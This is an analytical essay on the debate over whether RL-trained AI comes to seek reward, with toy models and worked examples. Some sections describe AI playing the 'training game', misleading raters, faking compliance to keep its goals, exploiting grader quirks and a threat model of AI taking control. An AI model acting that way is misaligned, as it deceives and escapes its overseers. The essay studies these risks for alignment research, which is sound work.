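- Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them, and an agent busy with a task usually doesn't.
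- Before an agent comes to seek reward, it will come to seek something that accompanies reward in training, such as trash landing in the can.
- An agent that cares about trash and understands its own training will avoid experiences that would make it care about reward instead.

The arguments depend on one another. If an agent can learn to seek reward as early as it learns to seek trash, it has no earlier goal to protect from reward-seeking.

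### Does the thought have to come first?

Turner originally argued that a network must already think about reward to learn to seek it, because reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Christiano applied this general rule to GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next word of a text. A network with random weights doesn't think about what words mean. If training could strengthen only the thoughts a network already had, GPT-3 should never have got beyond statistical associations between words, and Christiano asked why Turner wasn't surprised that it had.

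Turner replied that he had never meant that training only reshuffles existing thoughts. He had mentioned in a footnote that training turns random noise into image classifiers. He also thought GPT-3 was a different case because it was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the training process has the right answer and computes the exact direction toward it.

Suppose a network gives the right next word a probability of 0.01%. In supervised learning, the update raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.9999, whatever word the network would have chosen. In REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for the right word and no baseline, the update raises the score only when the network chooses that word, which happens once in 10,000 attempts on average, so the average update is 10,000 times smaller.

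The network must take an action before training can reinforce it, but this requirement doesn't apply to the thoughts behind the action. Once the network has taken a rewarded action, the policy-gradient formula gives an exact direction for every weight, including weights that had little to do with the choice, so the update can build up a calculation that was barely present. The robot has to pick up a can before training can reinforce picking up cans, but training can push it toward doing so for the sake of the reward even if it had a different reason at first.

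In November 2022 Turner withdrew the rule as a general truth, telling Christiano that it was probably accurate in many cases but imprecise or wrong for reasons like the GPT-3 example. A weaker version still holds, because the size of the update to a connection depends on how active the unit feeding it was, and a silent unit's outgoing connections don't change. Training therefore builds faster on calculations that are already running, as in Turner's example of the person whose fear of wolves spreads to bears. An agent that never thinks about reward will probably be slow to start seeking it. How slow depends on how hard training pushes it to do so, and Christiano thought the push was steady.

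### Christiano's selection argument

Christiano argues that once an AI understands the world well, a policy that picks whichever actions it predicts will be rewarded should generally score higher than one that only tries to do the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent, which makes many small weight changes in directions that improve the score, to select the reward-seeking policies over time. He adds that the argument works just as well for small fragments of policies.

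The argument depends on a difference between getting reward and completing the task, and Christiano thought there nearly always is one. He wrote that the two differ even for the behaviour developers intend, unless the developers take extraordinary pains to provide perfect reward signals. Suppose human raters score a chatbot's answers and slightly prefer confident ones. A policy that aims only for accuracy writes "probably" where it is unsure, so it scores slightly lower on average than one that leaves the word out to please the raters.

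This is Finnveden's case of small, constant deviations. Limits on exploration give no protection, because a chatbot writes both confident and hesitant answers every day. Christiano concluded that Turner must instead be claiming that gradient descent has trouble reaching reward-seeking policies even without an exploration problem, and he didn't see why it would.

Turner wrote that he knew of no good mechanistic story in which very smart AIs end up primarily optimizing a reward signal, and that he would love to hear one. Christiano replied that when gradient descent could learn either model A or model B, A's lower loss is already "a strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" for why it would learn A. Turner answered, in part, that by "mechanistic" he meant an account of the causal chain by which something happens, whereas Christiano had explained why it should happen. He allowed that Christiano's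 might be a good argument for why it should.

Much of this disagreement is about a word, but not all of it. Suppose a network already acts for the sake of reward in some episodes and from the other motive in others. The difference in reward then causes the change, because it determines how much each update strengthens one motive relative to the other. In that case, Christiano's explanation is mechanistic in Turner's sense too. But if the network never acts for the sake of reward, the higher score that a reward-seeking policy would get has no effect by itself. Something first has to produce the motive, and Turner wanted an explanation of that step.

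Byrnes raised a different objection in a reply to Finnveden. He agreed that the higher-scoring policy wins when other things are equal, but said they often aren't. Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, can favour one policy even when another has systematically earned slightly more reward.

### What a 2% advantage does

To see how much the argument can establish, suppose a network acts from one of two motives in each episode. When it tries to do the task, it earns an average reward of 1. When it tries to get reward, it earns 1.02, because it caters to small quirks of the grader. At the start of training, it seeks reward in 0.01% of episodes.

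The calculation is simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of episodes with reward-seeking. Log-odds are zero when p is one half. Suppose each training step raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by its reward advantage, 0.02. A starting share of 0.01% has log-odds of about −9.21, so reward-seeking reaches half of all episodes after 9.21 / 0.02, or about 460 steps. Another 460 steps take it to 99.99%.

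That is fast for such a small advantage, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The advantage stays at 2%, so the network never gets better at earning reward by simply doing the task.
- Each step uses enough episodes for the averages to hold. With 100 episodes per step, 99% of the early steps would contain no reward-seeking at all.
- The motive is one thing, so strengthening it in one episode strengthens it in all the others.
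- Thinking about reward costs nothing.
- The log-odds really do grow by the full advantage at each step.

The last assumption does most of the work. It holds, nearly enough, if developers keep episodes in proportion to their reward and train the network to imitate the ones they kept. The odds of reward-seeking then multiply by 1.02 each round, and the motive needs 465 rounds to reach half. REINFORCE behaves differently if a single weight controls the choice of motive, as in the example of the button that paid 100. The expected change in that weight is the advantage times p × (1 − p), which at a share of 0.01% is 10,000 times smaller. With a learning rate of 1, the numbers are:

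| Starting share of reward-seeking | Steps to reach half, if log-odds grow by the advantage | Steps to reach half, under REINFORCE with one weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 660 |
| 1% | 230 | 5,400 |
| 0.01% | 460 | 500,000 |
| One in a million | 690 | 50 million |

In the middle column the starting share hardly matters, so Christiano's argument holds almost regardless of what the network was like before training. In the right-hand column the starting share determines nearly everything, because training may well end before a rare motive has grown much. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls this second pattern rich-get-richer: the solution a network learns can depend significantly on the strategies it tries at the start. Experiments are needed to tell which column better describes how a motive spreads through a large network.

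The result also depends on the assumption that thinking about reward doesn't lower the reward the network receives. If working out what the grader rewards lowers the network's reward by 0.01 per episode, perhaps because developers penalize long reasoning, the net advantage halves and the motive needs about 920 steps in the middle column instead of 460. A reduction of 0.02 stops the growth. With a reduction of 0.03, the log-odds fall by 0.01 per step, and after 460 steps the share has dropped from 0.01% to 0.0001%.

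Reward-seeking takes extra reasoning, so a simpler strategy can also outcompete it. Suppose the chatbot gets into the habit of writing confidently. It collects the extra 2% without working out what any rater will like. Christiano partly anticipated this when he wrote that the best policies may not pursue reward explicitly, because complex stews of heuristics may be faster or simpler. Such a chatbot exploits its raters' preference for confidence, but it isn't reward-seeking, since it would go on sounding confident if it learned that today's raters prefer doubt. Christiano's comparison between "get reward" and "do the task" omits this habit, which should usually beat both in a familiar task with a fixed grader. Reward-seeking does better when the graders or the tasks keep changing and old habits stop working.

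### Wei Dai's story

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion under the essay, took up Turner's request for a mechanistic story and offered one:

- The developers show the agent its reward as one of its inputs, besides using the number for updates.
- The agent has become curious, so it wonders what this number is, and notices that it goes up and down with its own behaviour.
- The agent has also learned to explore, or to philosophize, and at some point asks itself whether trying to increase the number would be a good idea.
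- It answers that this would be a bad idea. But a slightly modified agent that answered "good" would get more reward, so training pushes it that way.

Wei Dai thought this was likely enough to take seriously, though not guaranteed. He was also puzzled by Turner's claim that there was no strong reason to bring the reward-optimizer hypothesis "to our attention". Finding a mechanistic story had taken Dai conscious effort, and he couldn't see how anyone would find one without first paying attention to the hypothesis. Turner agreed that he had been hyperbolic and softened the passage.

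Pope objected to the last step of the story. He wrote that the algorithm has no way to detect that a different answer would have received more reward. If the agent never tries answering "good", there is no gradient toward that answer.

Another commenter didn't believe this, arguing that if one weight in the network set how hard the agent tries to get reward, the gradient for that weight would surely point toward trying harder. A third participant thought Pope meant the usual limit on exploration, that training can't reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of how the network generalizes.

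Under the policy-gradient formula, the weight on reward-seeking goes up if trying harder for reward would have made a successful action more likely, even if the agent was barely trying at the time. The weight doesn't change if it affects only actions the agent never takes, such as pressing a button in a locked cupboard. The commenter is therefore right about everyday tasks, and Pope is right about exotic ones. In a language model that writes out its reasoning, the answer "good" is an action with some probability, so Pope's objection depends on how small that probability is.

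Turner's own objection was that the commenter was "assuming the whole ball game away" by supposing that the network already contained a weight for caring about reward. He guessed that a freshly initialized network has no gradient toward noticing the stored reward and acting to increase it. He also described what he called *gradient starvation*. An agent with a fixed habit of grabbing and licking any lollipop it sees already takes the rewarded action, so no update is left to build a more elaborate motive for it. With a baseline this follows directly, because an action that earns exactly the expected reward produces no update. The argument is good where the habit earns as much as reward-seeking would, but it fails where reward-seeking consistently earns more.

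The commenter agreed that gradient starvation is a real reason to think reward-seeking is unlikely to be learned, but argued that this depends on how the system is trained. Someone could design a training schedule that favours caring about reward, and somebody probably would in order to build a system that copes with new environments without further training. Even model-free training can produce a network that pursues reward using an algorithm of its own, as noted in the comment under *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

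Turner asked why, if the argument worked, it didn't apply to people, most of whom never become addicts. The commenter replied that Turner seemed reassured that addiction happens only sometimes, whereas the commenter was alarmed that it happens at all. The commenter also did not expect the strategy of avoiding heroin because other people speak badly of it to scale to superintelligence. Turner wasn't sure. He thought that telling an AI early on how pressing the reward button would change its values gives it useful information, whatever its values are.

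In the same exchange, Turner said he mostly expected that a motive to get reward would not be present in the network when training began. He conceded that if it was present, he expected it to favour rewarded actions and grow into a substantial influence, though he was very uncertain about this. His disagreement with the commenter had narrowed to whether the network has this motive at the start.

### Agents that protect their goals

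Turner also argued that an intelligent agent with some other goal will refuse to become a reward-seeker, just as the agent that loved raspberries refused the blueberry worth 100. He thought this holds for nearly any goal, because keeping a goal usually helps the agent achieve it.

An agent can guard against a change in its goals only after it has learned to predict the change. Turner considered the possibility that an AI hits the reward button by accident early in training, and he recommended keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. The advice is sensible, but it implies that early contact with the button could make a reward-seeker of an agent that can't yet predict those effects.

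Language models constantly face something like the button. The agent that loves raspberries can stay out of the maze, but a language model can't avoid its grader, which scores every answer. Suppose a model cares about correct code, and the grader gives 2% more to code with decorative comments. If the model leaves the comments out, its answer scores slightly below versions that include them. The model is still trained on that answer even though it didn't seek reward, and the update makes it less likely to leave comments out.

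The model can also protect its goal of writing correct code by adding the comments because they score well, which gives training less reason to change that goal. This is deception as the 2019 paper describes it, and it is also reward-seeking as a means of keeping the goal. So when training grades everything an agent does, an agent that tries to preserve its goal can end up seeking reward, which on the not-learned reading should hardly ever happen.

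The threat model that Cotra published in the same month as Turner's essay describes a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings as reward. Alex comes to understand its situation and starts "playing the training game", which means doing whatever will get the best ratings, including misleading the raters when that helps. Once Alex is powerful and widely deployed, it has reason to take control from humans. Cotra argues that this remains true even if Alex is not motivated by reward itself, since it could play the game to pursue some other goal.

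Whether the essay contradicts this threat model, as Ngo had asked, depends on the reading:

- On the definition reading there is no conflict. Cotra argues from which behaviour scores best and does not appeal to the meaning of "reinforcement learning".
- On the terminal-goal reading there is no conflict either, because an Alex that wants something else can play the training game as a means.
- On the optimality reading there is at most a small one. Alex has to find strategies that beat honest work, but not the best strategy there is.
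- On the not-learned reading the conflict is direct, because playing the training game is reward-seeking.

The essay therefore contradicts Cotra only to the extent that it supports its strongest reading, that reward-seeking is unlikely to be learned at all. Shah's partial disagreement with her would also have to rest on that reading, or else concern how likely each step is.

In *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra writes that expecting a powerful model not to play the training game amounts to claiming that we understand "a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal". She would feel better if researchers had often predicted such failures correctly. They might predict, for instance, that a model will approach purple objects because that goal is more natural for gradient descent, and then show that it does. She expects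 most people, including those far less worried than she is, to think such results very hard to produce.

Turner and Cotra disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Turner sees reward as one of many things a policy might come to pursue, so he thinks anyone who singles it out owes an explanation. Cotra sees getting reward as what training does, so she wants an explanation from anyone who expects a shortfall. The CoinRun experiment isn't the kind of result she asked for, because running right earned as much reward in training as seeking the coin did, so gradient descent wasn't suboptimal there. A result that counted against Cotra would need a model that can play the training game, and would get more reward in training by doing so, but still keeps to the task. Her demand is reasonable for the steady gaps that come with human raters, where the behaviour that earns more reward turns up every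 day. It is too strict for rare opportunities, since the toy calculation with the one-in-a-million button already predicts how gradient descent will fall short.

### What pretraining changed

In 2022, Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to arise early in training to become a system's main goal, but that the system wouldn't yet have the concept of reward. The robot in his example knew nothing about reward when it started to learn. He thought the same reasoning applied to people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they hear of the brain's reward system.

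In December 2025 Turner wrote that he no longer endorses this argument. Language models learn about "reward" and "reward optimization" in pretraining, so they may already be thinking about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen those thoughts into values. He said that in 2022 he hadn't deeply understood language models and had been most comfortable thinking about an embodied robot and a reward button.

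He gave further reasons why he now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did then. One is a self-fulfilling stereotype. Pretraining exposes a model to many claims that smart AIs always try to get reward, and if the model comes to regard itself as a smart AI, it may predict that it will behave that way and then do so. Another is that language models have proved easier to steer than he expected. He thinks it would be easy to make one prioritize reward by telling it to. He suggested that developers could also train a model to prioritize reward by instructing it to complete its tasks in order to maximize a numerical reward, then training it on the resulting answers with the instruction removed.

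There is some direct evidence that models can have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that was about to enter alignment training, the stage meant to make it behave as its developers intend. Nearly any interaction, especially one that touched on reward, led the model to reason at great length about what the environment was really for, with several layers of guessing what "they" would want it to think. This reasoning was so tangled that it permitted nearly any interpretation, so it is weak evidence of the model's motive, but it does show that the model had thoughts about reward.

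Turner's concession, together with his earlier remark that a motive already present in the network would probably grow, removes his main objection to Christiano's argument. Turner's argument about correlates of reward survives in a changed form. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, but it has usually also trained on many examples of helpful answers, so it starts with a strong inclination to do what the user asks. Both motives are present, but helpfulness has a large head start. As in the table of starting shares, the outcome depends on the size of that head start and how quickly the updates reduce it.

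Turner has said that a credible published result could refute his forecast about reward optimizers. It would have to show a system that chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in diverse contexts, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour would also have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. An AI that constantly asks what its grader wants, and writes its answers accordingly, would not refute this forecast, but it would be a plain counterexample to the not-learned reading.

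### Toy scaling laws

*Physics of RL*, a forum post of March 2026, models the dispute mathematically. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across many environments, for its own sake or as a means, and then acts accordingly. This definition covers everything that is unlikely to be learned on the not-learned reading. The post does not assume that even endless training would produce such a model, because a network could in principle memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and never represent reward.

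The model sorts every episode into one of two classes, with reward-seeking reasoning and without it. The expected reward in an environment is

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, S is the average reward of the episodes with it, and L the average reward of the episodes without it. The author calls L the *local skill*, because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. When S is larger than L there is a positive *skill gap*, like the 2% in the calculation above. Unlike that calculation, the model lets both skills improve with practice, each faster the more often the network uses it, and both can reach a perfect score. Practice in one environment also carries over in part to others, for the skills and for the tendency to think about reward.

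With one environment, reward-seeking can win by starting ahead in skill, provided that the local skill doesn't catch up too fast, or by starting level or behind and improving fast enough to overtake. A commenter thought this second way was a useful addition to the behavioural selection model, which had left out the possibility that training may favour a motive because its skill is easier to improve. Thinking explicitly about reward might help an AI discover good strategies, but the commenter added that narrower drives might do this better by making the relevant strategies more obvious.

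The equations for many environments are the same as those for a single environment with faster learning, and the speedup depends on how much learning carries over from one environment to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that thinking about reward carries over completely and local habits not at all. In 100 environments, the network then gets 100 times as much practice at thinking about reward, but no more practice at each local habit. More varied training therefore shifts the balance toward reward-seeking, a possibility Turner allowed for in 2022.

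The post's main result is about *critical diversity*, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this number. The relation is nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. A low starting probability, which was central to the exchange between Turner and his critics, can delay reward-seeking in this model, but reward-seeking eventually takes over if developers keep adding varied tasks.

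A more elaborate version gives every environment its own starting values and learning speeds, and lets less learning carry over between environments that are less alike. The author simulated up to 10,000 environments in three different layouts and found the same kind of relation in each. Only the slopes are meaningful, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the numbers manageable. The result holds only if reward-seeking confers an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills do.

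Turner and Christiano disagreed about these conditions, so the model can't show who is right, only what follows if Christiano is right about the skill gap. The author says the assumptions may be unrealistic and the details shouldn't be taken too seriously. One simplification works against reward-seeking, because in the model an AI that reasons about reward gets no help from the local habits it has learned, though in reality it probably would. Another works in favour of reward-seeking. The author notes in a footnote that the claim that reward-seeking is always advantageous ignores speed penalties, such as a penalty on the length of written reasoning.

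For this reason, one commenter asked for the model to account for the capacity each skill takes up, and thought this could favor either outcome. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skill doesn't, learning one general skill takes less capacity than learning thousands of narrow ones, and reward-seeking should win out however rare it is at first. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill in each environment, the network does better to use its capacity for the local skill.

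The same commenter considered whether carrying over between environments distinguishes reward-seeking, and decided that it doesn't, because arithmetic also carries over very well and has nothing to do with reward. The author agreed. The motive "work out what the user wants and do it" also applies in every environment. Because the model has only two classes, this motive falls among the local skills, although it is nothing like a local habit. If it had its own class, variety in environments would favour it as much as it favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking's only remaining advantage would come from the steady gap between what users want and what graders reward, minus the effort of thinking about the grader.

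The author considers it hopeless to test the theoretical model on existing training runs, because nobody could isolate its individual assumptions, and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would take a language model and a set of tasks where thinking about reward helps, raise the language model's tendency to think about reward until it shows up often enough to study, and train on each task separately. They would then train on several tasks at once and check whether reward-seeking can start out rarer and still take over. A natural addition would be a group of tasks where the user's wishes and the grader's agree exactly, because a model that serves the user should do just as well on them as one that seeks reward.

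## Which learning algorithms the claim covers

Most of the toy calculations so far have used a policy-gradient update, and Turner's essay seems to be about that setting. In September 2023, fourteen months after publishing *Reward is not the optimization target*, he added a note at the top saying that it "addresses the model-free policy gradient setting", including PPO and REINFORCE. Some readers took the note as a retreat from the original claim. If they are right, the essay makes no prediction about agents that plan, such as people and perhaps today's language models.

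### What the note restricts

Turner thought the choice of algorithm might matter for his forecast that trained agents won't primarily value reward. He had started with model-free methods and later considered a few model-based ones, and he believed that "the key lessons apply to the general case", though the setup would affect which values an agent acquires. He also allowed that some algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers. He thought the choice shouldn't matter for his other claim, that reward is a reinforcement schedule and not a goal, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute updates.

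The most persistent critic of the essay's scope is Gwern, who writes about machine learning under that name. In an argument over whether training selects for agents that plan, he quoted Turner to show that the essay doesn't apply to model-based algorithms. Turner replied that Gwern had misunderstood him, and that only the essay's analysis was limited to model-free algorithms, not its lesson. In a footnote to a revised version of the essay, he wrote that he expected to draw similar conclusions about model-based algorithms. Yet his December 2025 restatement again limits the empirical claim to policy-gradient training, and he has argued much less fully for extending it to other algorithms.

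Christiano wrote in 2022 that it would be "a huge caveat" if the essay covered neither policy gradients nor the kind of model-based control that people use in practice, and that many of its implications for AI safety would then need another look. The note keeps policy gradients, so at most the part of his caveat about model-based control applies. Byrnes's version, about human-like model-based learners, would have drawn almost the opposite boundary to Turner's.

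Whether writers before 2022 were wrong also depends on which algorithms they meant. Turner has criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a reinforcement learner's final goal is to maximize future reward. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom was describing algorithms that gradually build an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program learning to rate positions, and not REINFORCE. Another participant recalled that the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, DQN and AlphaGo, choose moves by comparing learned estimates, and that many people expected future AI to plan with a model. That expectation was reasonable then, but developers now train their best language models with variants of policy gradients. Turner's setting is therefore the most relevant to current training, even if Bostrom was describing a different one.

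### Planners that search on reward

Turner makes an exception for systems that get most of their "optimization power" from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, which he says do optimize reward. The purest case is AIXI, a theoretical planner. Turner wrote that it will always kill you and then wirehead forever, unless you give it something like a constant reward function. Another exception is a program that searches a game tree down to positions where it reads off the actual reward. He doesn't think AIXI tells us much about real systems, because he knows of no real training method that approaches it as the system gets more capable.

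Developers can easily build a small exception to the claim by accident when they use *best-of-n sampling*. They have a trained language model write n answers to the same question, score each with a reward model, and show the user the one with the highest score. One commenter thought it reasonable to call this optimizing for reward, and under Turner's criterion it is. Suppose a model writes an answer that fools the reward model 1% of the time, and such answers always score highest. A user who gets one answer sees such an answer 1% of the time. With n = 100, at least one answer fools the reward model in about 63% of cases (1 − 0.99^100), and the user sees it. The model's weights are the same in both setups, and the reward-maximizing step is in the code around the model.

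It is less clear whether the claim covers Q-learning. One reader of the essay asked whether reward is the target there, since a Q-learner calculates the expected return of each action and picks the highest. But the Q-learner maximizes a stored estimate of that return. Suppose it has learned that one action is worth 0.8 and another 0.2. If the developers freeze the estimates and swap the rewards, it still picks the action marked 0.8, just as the frozen trash robot went on picking up cans. A planner that reads the new reward function would switch immediately.

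### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a learned estimate with a search, and Turner and Gwern disagree about what the combination does. Its neural network rates a position by the expected result of the game. Before each move, a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* extends the lines of play that look most promising, asks the network to rate the positions where those lines stop, and averages the ratings back up the tree. At each point in the search it follows the move with the largest value of

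Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the average rating of the positions reached through move a, and u(s, a) is a bonus that encourages the program to try neglected moves. A finished game supplies the actual reward, but a search rarely reaches the end of the game from an early position.

Turner does not expect this system as a whole to optimize its reward. It searches over the output of a learned evaluator, and he thinks it may pursue something that was correlated with reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". Gwern finds this baffling. He argues that, given enough search, the program works through the true game tree with the true reward at every end point, so errors in the network's ratings stop affecting the result. He sees the network as a cache, a store of answers that saves the search from redoing its work, and a cache doesn't change what a calculation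 computes. He also points out that these programs give up territory or pieces when they are ahead to make the win safer, and take large risks when they are behind, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

AlphaZero's sacrifices are good evidence that its goal isn't capturing pieces. They can't show whether it wants to win or wants the reward, because it gets its reward for winning, and Turner had listed winning among the things that merely accompany reward.

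Suppose the developers freeze AlphaZero's network and change the scoring of finished games so that a loss scores 1 and a win scores −1. In the opening, the search stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network's ratings, which are still higher for positions that used to lead to wins, so the program should play to win. A few moves from checkmate, the search reaches finished games and uses the new scores, so the program should start playing to lose. With unlimited search, it would play to lose from the first move. Gwern is therefore right about unlimited search, and Turner is right about the opening.

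Gwern could answer that further training would correct the network, and he wrote that "the dog wags the tail, sooner or later". That is true of a system that keeps training, but it may not be true of a program after its developers stop training it, because a cache filled under the old rule keeps returning the old answers.

In his revised footnote, Turner guessed that whether a program optimizes reward depends mainly on the fraction of its computation that comes from search at run time. By that measure, AlphaZero should count as a reward optimizer because it searches a great deal, but Turner denies that it is one. His other wording, about explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, fits his position better because it depends on what the program searches for.

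### A bandit whose arms swap

Gwern's more serious objection is that the essay's claim fails, "in any substantive sense", even for policy gradients, because training can produce a network that pursues reward, whatever the training algorithm does. This can happen through *meta-learning*, in which a slow outer algorithm, such as REINFORCE, shapes a network that then learns faster on its own while its weights stay fixed.

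His example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, uses a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot-machine arms that pay out at different rates. Suppose the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2. A *feedforward* network, which keeps no memory from one pull to the next, learns to pull left. If the developers then freeze the weights and swap the payout rates, it keeps pulling left and averages 20 payouts per 100 pulls instead of 80. The trash robot makes the same mistake, and Gwern agrees that this network does not optimize reward.

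Suppose we instead train a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from step to step, and include its past choices and payouts in its input. The training must also contain swaps, because otherwise "always pull left" earns as much as any cleverer policy. After a swap, the trained network pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets nothing, and changes arms, even though its weights stay the same.

How many failures should it take? Suppose the chance that a swap has just happened is 2%, and the network is on the arm that used to be good. A failure has probability 0.8 if the arms have swapped and 0.2 if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. Each payout divides them by 4. If n is the number of failures minus the number of payouts since the possible swap, then

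odds of a swap = (0.02 / 0.98) × 4^n = 4^n / 49

Let q be the probability of a swap. Staying gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.6q and changing arms gives 0.2 + 0.6q, so changing is better once q exceeds one half. After n straight failures, this happens when 4^n exceeds 49. q is about 7.5% after one failure, 25% after two and 57% after three, so the best policy changes arms after three straight failures. It has no reason to change earlier to gather information, because one arm's success probability is always one minus the other's, so pulling either arm is equally informative.

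If a swap can happen before every pull, with a 2% chance each time, the answer is still three failures. Gwern mentions five, which would be right at these payout rates if the prior probability of a swap were between about 0.1% and 0.4%. If the good arm always paid and the bad arm never did, a single failure would be enough.

The policy sometimes leaves a good arm by mistake. An arm that hasn't swapped fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the network then switches away until the payouts lead it back. After a real swap, it pulls the wrong arm about 5.6 times on average, counting relapses, and collects about 77 payouts in 100 pulls, compared with 20 for the feedforward network.

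REINFORCE acts on this gap. In training episodes with a swap, a network that happens to change arms after several failures earns a higher return for the rest of the episode than one that keeps the same arm. The update strengthens whatever made changing more likely, including the connections that carry the record of past payouts. The network learns to predict swaps because policies that do so get more reward, even though no step in REINFORCE itself predicts a swap or represents an arm.

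The cases so far line up like this:

| System | How it picks an action | After the payouts swap, with weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network trained by policy gradient | Learned probabilities | Stays with the old arm |
| Q-learner with no memory | Highest stored estimate of return | Stays with the old arm |
| Planner that reads the new reward function | Highest calculated reward | Changes at once |
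| Recurrent network trained by policy gradient on swaps | Learned probabilities that depend on past payouts | Changes after about three failures |

The two policy-gradient networks behave differently, although the same algorithm trained both. We therefore can't reliably infer from the training algorithm whether a network follows reward. Gwern makes the same point with evolution, which doesn't plan but produced people who plan to win at Go. He adds that no sharp line separates networks with a memory from those without, since a large feedforward network that never stops training could in principle use its weight updates as a record of what has been rewarded.

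### Does following payouts count as optimizing reward?

The recurrent network counts against the not-learned reading because it changes its behavior when it gets information about which arm gives reward. The trash robot faced the same test when the human would press the button only for cans from the kitchen. Gwern notes that if the input named the arm that currently gives reward, the network would learn to use that too, and would switch arms without failing first.

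Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is harder to apply, because it requires a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, and a bandit has no task apart from getting payouts. The trash robot can have one. Suppose it has a memory and a display that records each press. In some training episodes the human presses for cans, in others for bottles, and she sometimes switches halfway. After training, with the weights frozen, she switches from pressing for cans to pressing for bottles. The robot bins a few more cans without getting a press, then leaves the rest on the floor and collects bottles. If its task is collecting cans, it has chosen reward without the task over the task without reward.

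But "reliably" covers more than this. The robot may only have learned to collect whatever kind of object earned presses recently, and it never practiced walking to the button in training. Whether it would press the button itself depends on how far the habit generalizes, and the bandit example doesn't settle that.

Gwern gives another reason for caution, though he draws a different lesson from it. Once the recurrent network has solved the bandit, he says, you can replace it with a one-line rule that keeps the same arm if the recent payouts add up to more than some threshold and otherwise switches. The rule behaves almost identically and takes millions fewer calculations per decision. Few people would say that it wants payouts, but Turner's definition looks only at choices, so by his test both the rule and the network want them. Someone who holds the terminal-goal reading and takes "wants"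 to mean more than a pattern of choices can dismiss both examples.

During training, the payout the network receives as input always matches the payout used to scale its updates. Suppose that after training the developers show the network a 1 whenever it pulls left but record a real payout only when it pulls right. The network will stay on the left arm, because the displayed number is the only one that can affect its choice.

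Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes learning at two levels, in which a slow outer loss, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, trains and constrains a fast inner loss that is "possibly misguided". A firm that plans by the wrong internal targets keeps working toward them until it goes bankrupt. Elsewhere Gwern accepts that the inner level may escape correction indefinitely, because the outer process can be too slow, can stop, or can be changed by what it produced. In that case the network pursues a learned stand-in for reward, which is close to what Turner predicts.

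The bandit example shows that policy gradients can produce a policy that pursues reward. Turner didn't deny this, but he did forecast that it was unlikely, and the example weakens that forecast. It shows that following reward beats every fixed habit when the policy can observe or infer its reward and what earns reward keeps changing. The more often training meets those conditions, the weaker the case for the terminal-goal reading. There is still disagreement about what "reward" would then mean to the policy, but that disagreement doesn't support the not-learned reading.

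### People and language models

Gwern criticized the essay most bluntly in reply to a reader who had cited Turner to say that treating reward as the target is "technically incorrect", even for people. He called the essay harmful and wrote that its claims apply only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents that includes neither humans nor language models. He said that Turner concedes this, but that readers still come away with "a grossly inflated belief". The reader then settled on the more modest view that reward is sometimes the target.

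One such reader shows that the misreading happens, not how common it is, but the essay does invite it. Its leading example is a person eating pizza, and Turner uses the fact that most people don't wirehead to support his forecast about AI. Anyone who applies the lesson to people is following Turner, even if the note at the top points elsewhere. Gwern is also wrong to say that Turner concedes the point about planners in general, since Turner told him that the lesson is wider than the analysis. And Gwern overstates his own case when he says flatly that humans and language models optimize reward. In a longer answer, he wrote that there is "no hard and fast distinction" and that the result depends on the environment, the data, the computing power and how far training has converged.

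Seth Herd, who did research on dopamine and decision-making in the brain, agrees with Gwern about people but gives more of an argument. He thinks people use model-based learning for important decisions, so the essay doesn't cover them, and that they optimize for reward, but badly. Most people say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that would simulate a life of wonderful experiences, which seems to contradict Herd's view. Herd thinks they refuse because people estimate future reward by picturing a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging them, and the picture of an abandoned family outweighs many pleasant experiences that are harder to picture. He expects more rational agents to make this mistake less often, and so to optimize reward more strictly.

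This explanation is hard to test because it counts a refusal as a miscalculation and an acceptance as success. A critic replied that some very capable people refuse on reflection, and that a person can adopt a life goal and then care about it separately from the need that first made it attractive. Someone who gives up present pleasure for decades to secure a longer and happier life can already act for something other than immediate pleasure. Herd's view could still be right about agents that literally choose the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate that sum well. The dispute is over whether people are such agents, and Herd said he didn't know how anyone would test it.

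On language models the three disagree more than their labels suggest:

- Gwern groups Claude with the model-based learners. It learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who plan, and he thinks a network that imitates planners well enough becomes one. The training algorithm matters little to him. A small network, or one trained on random text, would not become an agent under either PPO or next-word prediction.
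- Herd accepts that language models are model-free in Turner's sense, so the essay is relevant to them. He worries less about it because he expects developers to turn them into agents with explicit goals, long before they form a general idea of "whatever brings reward".
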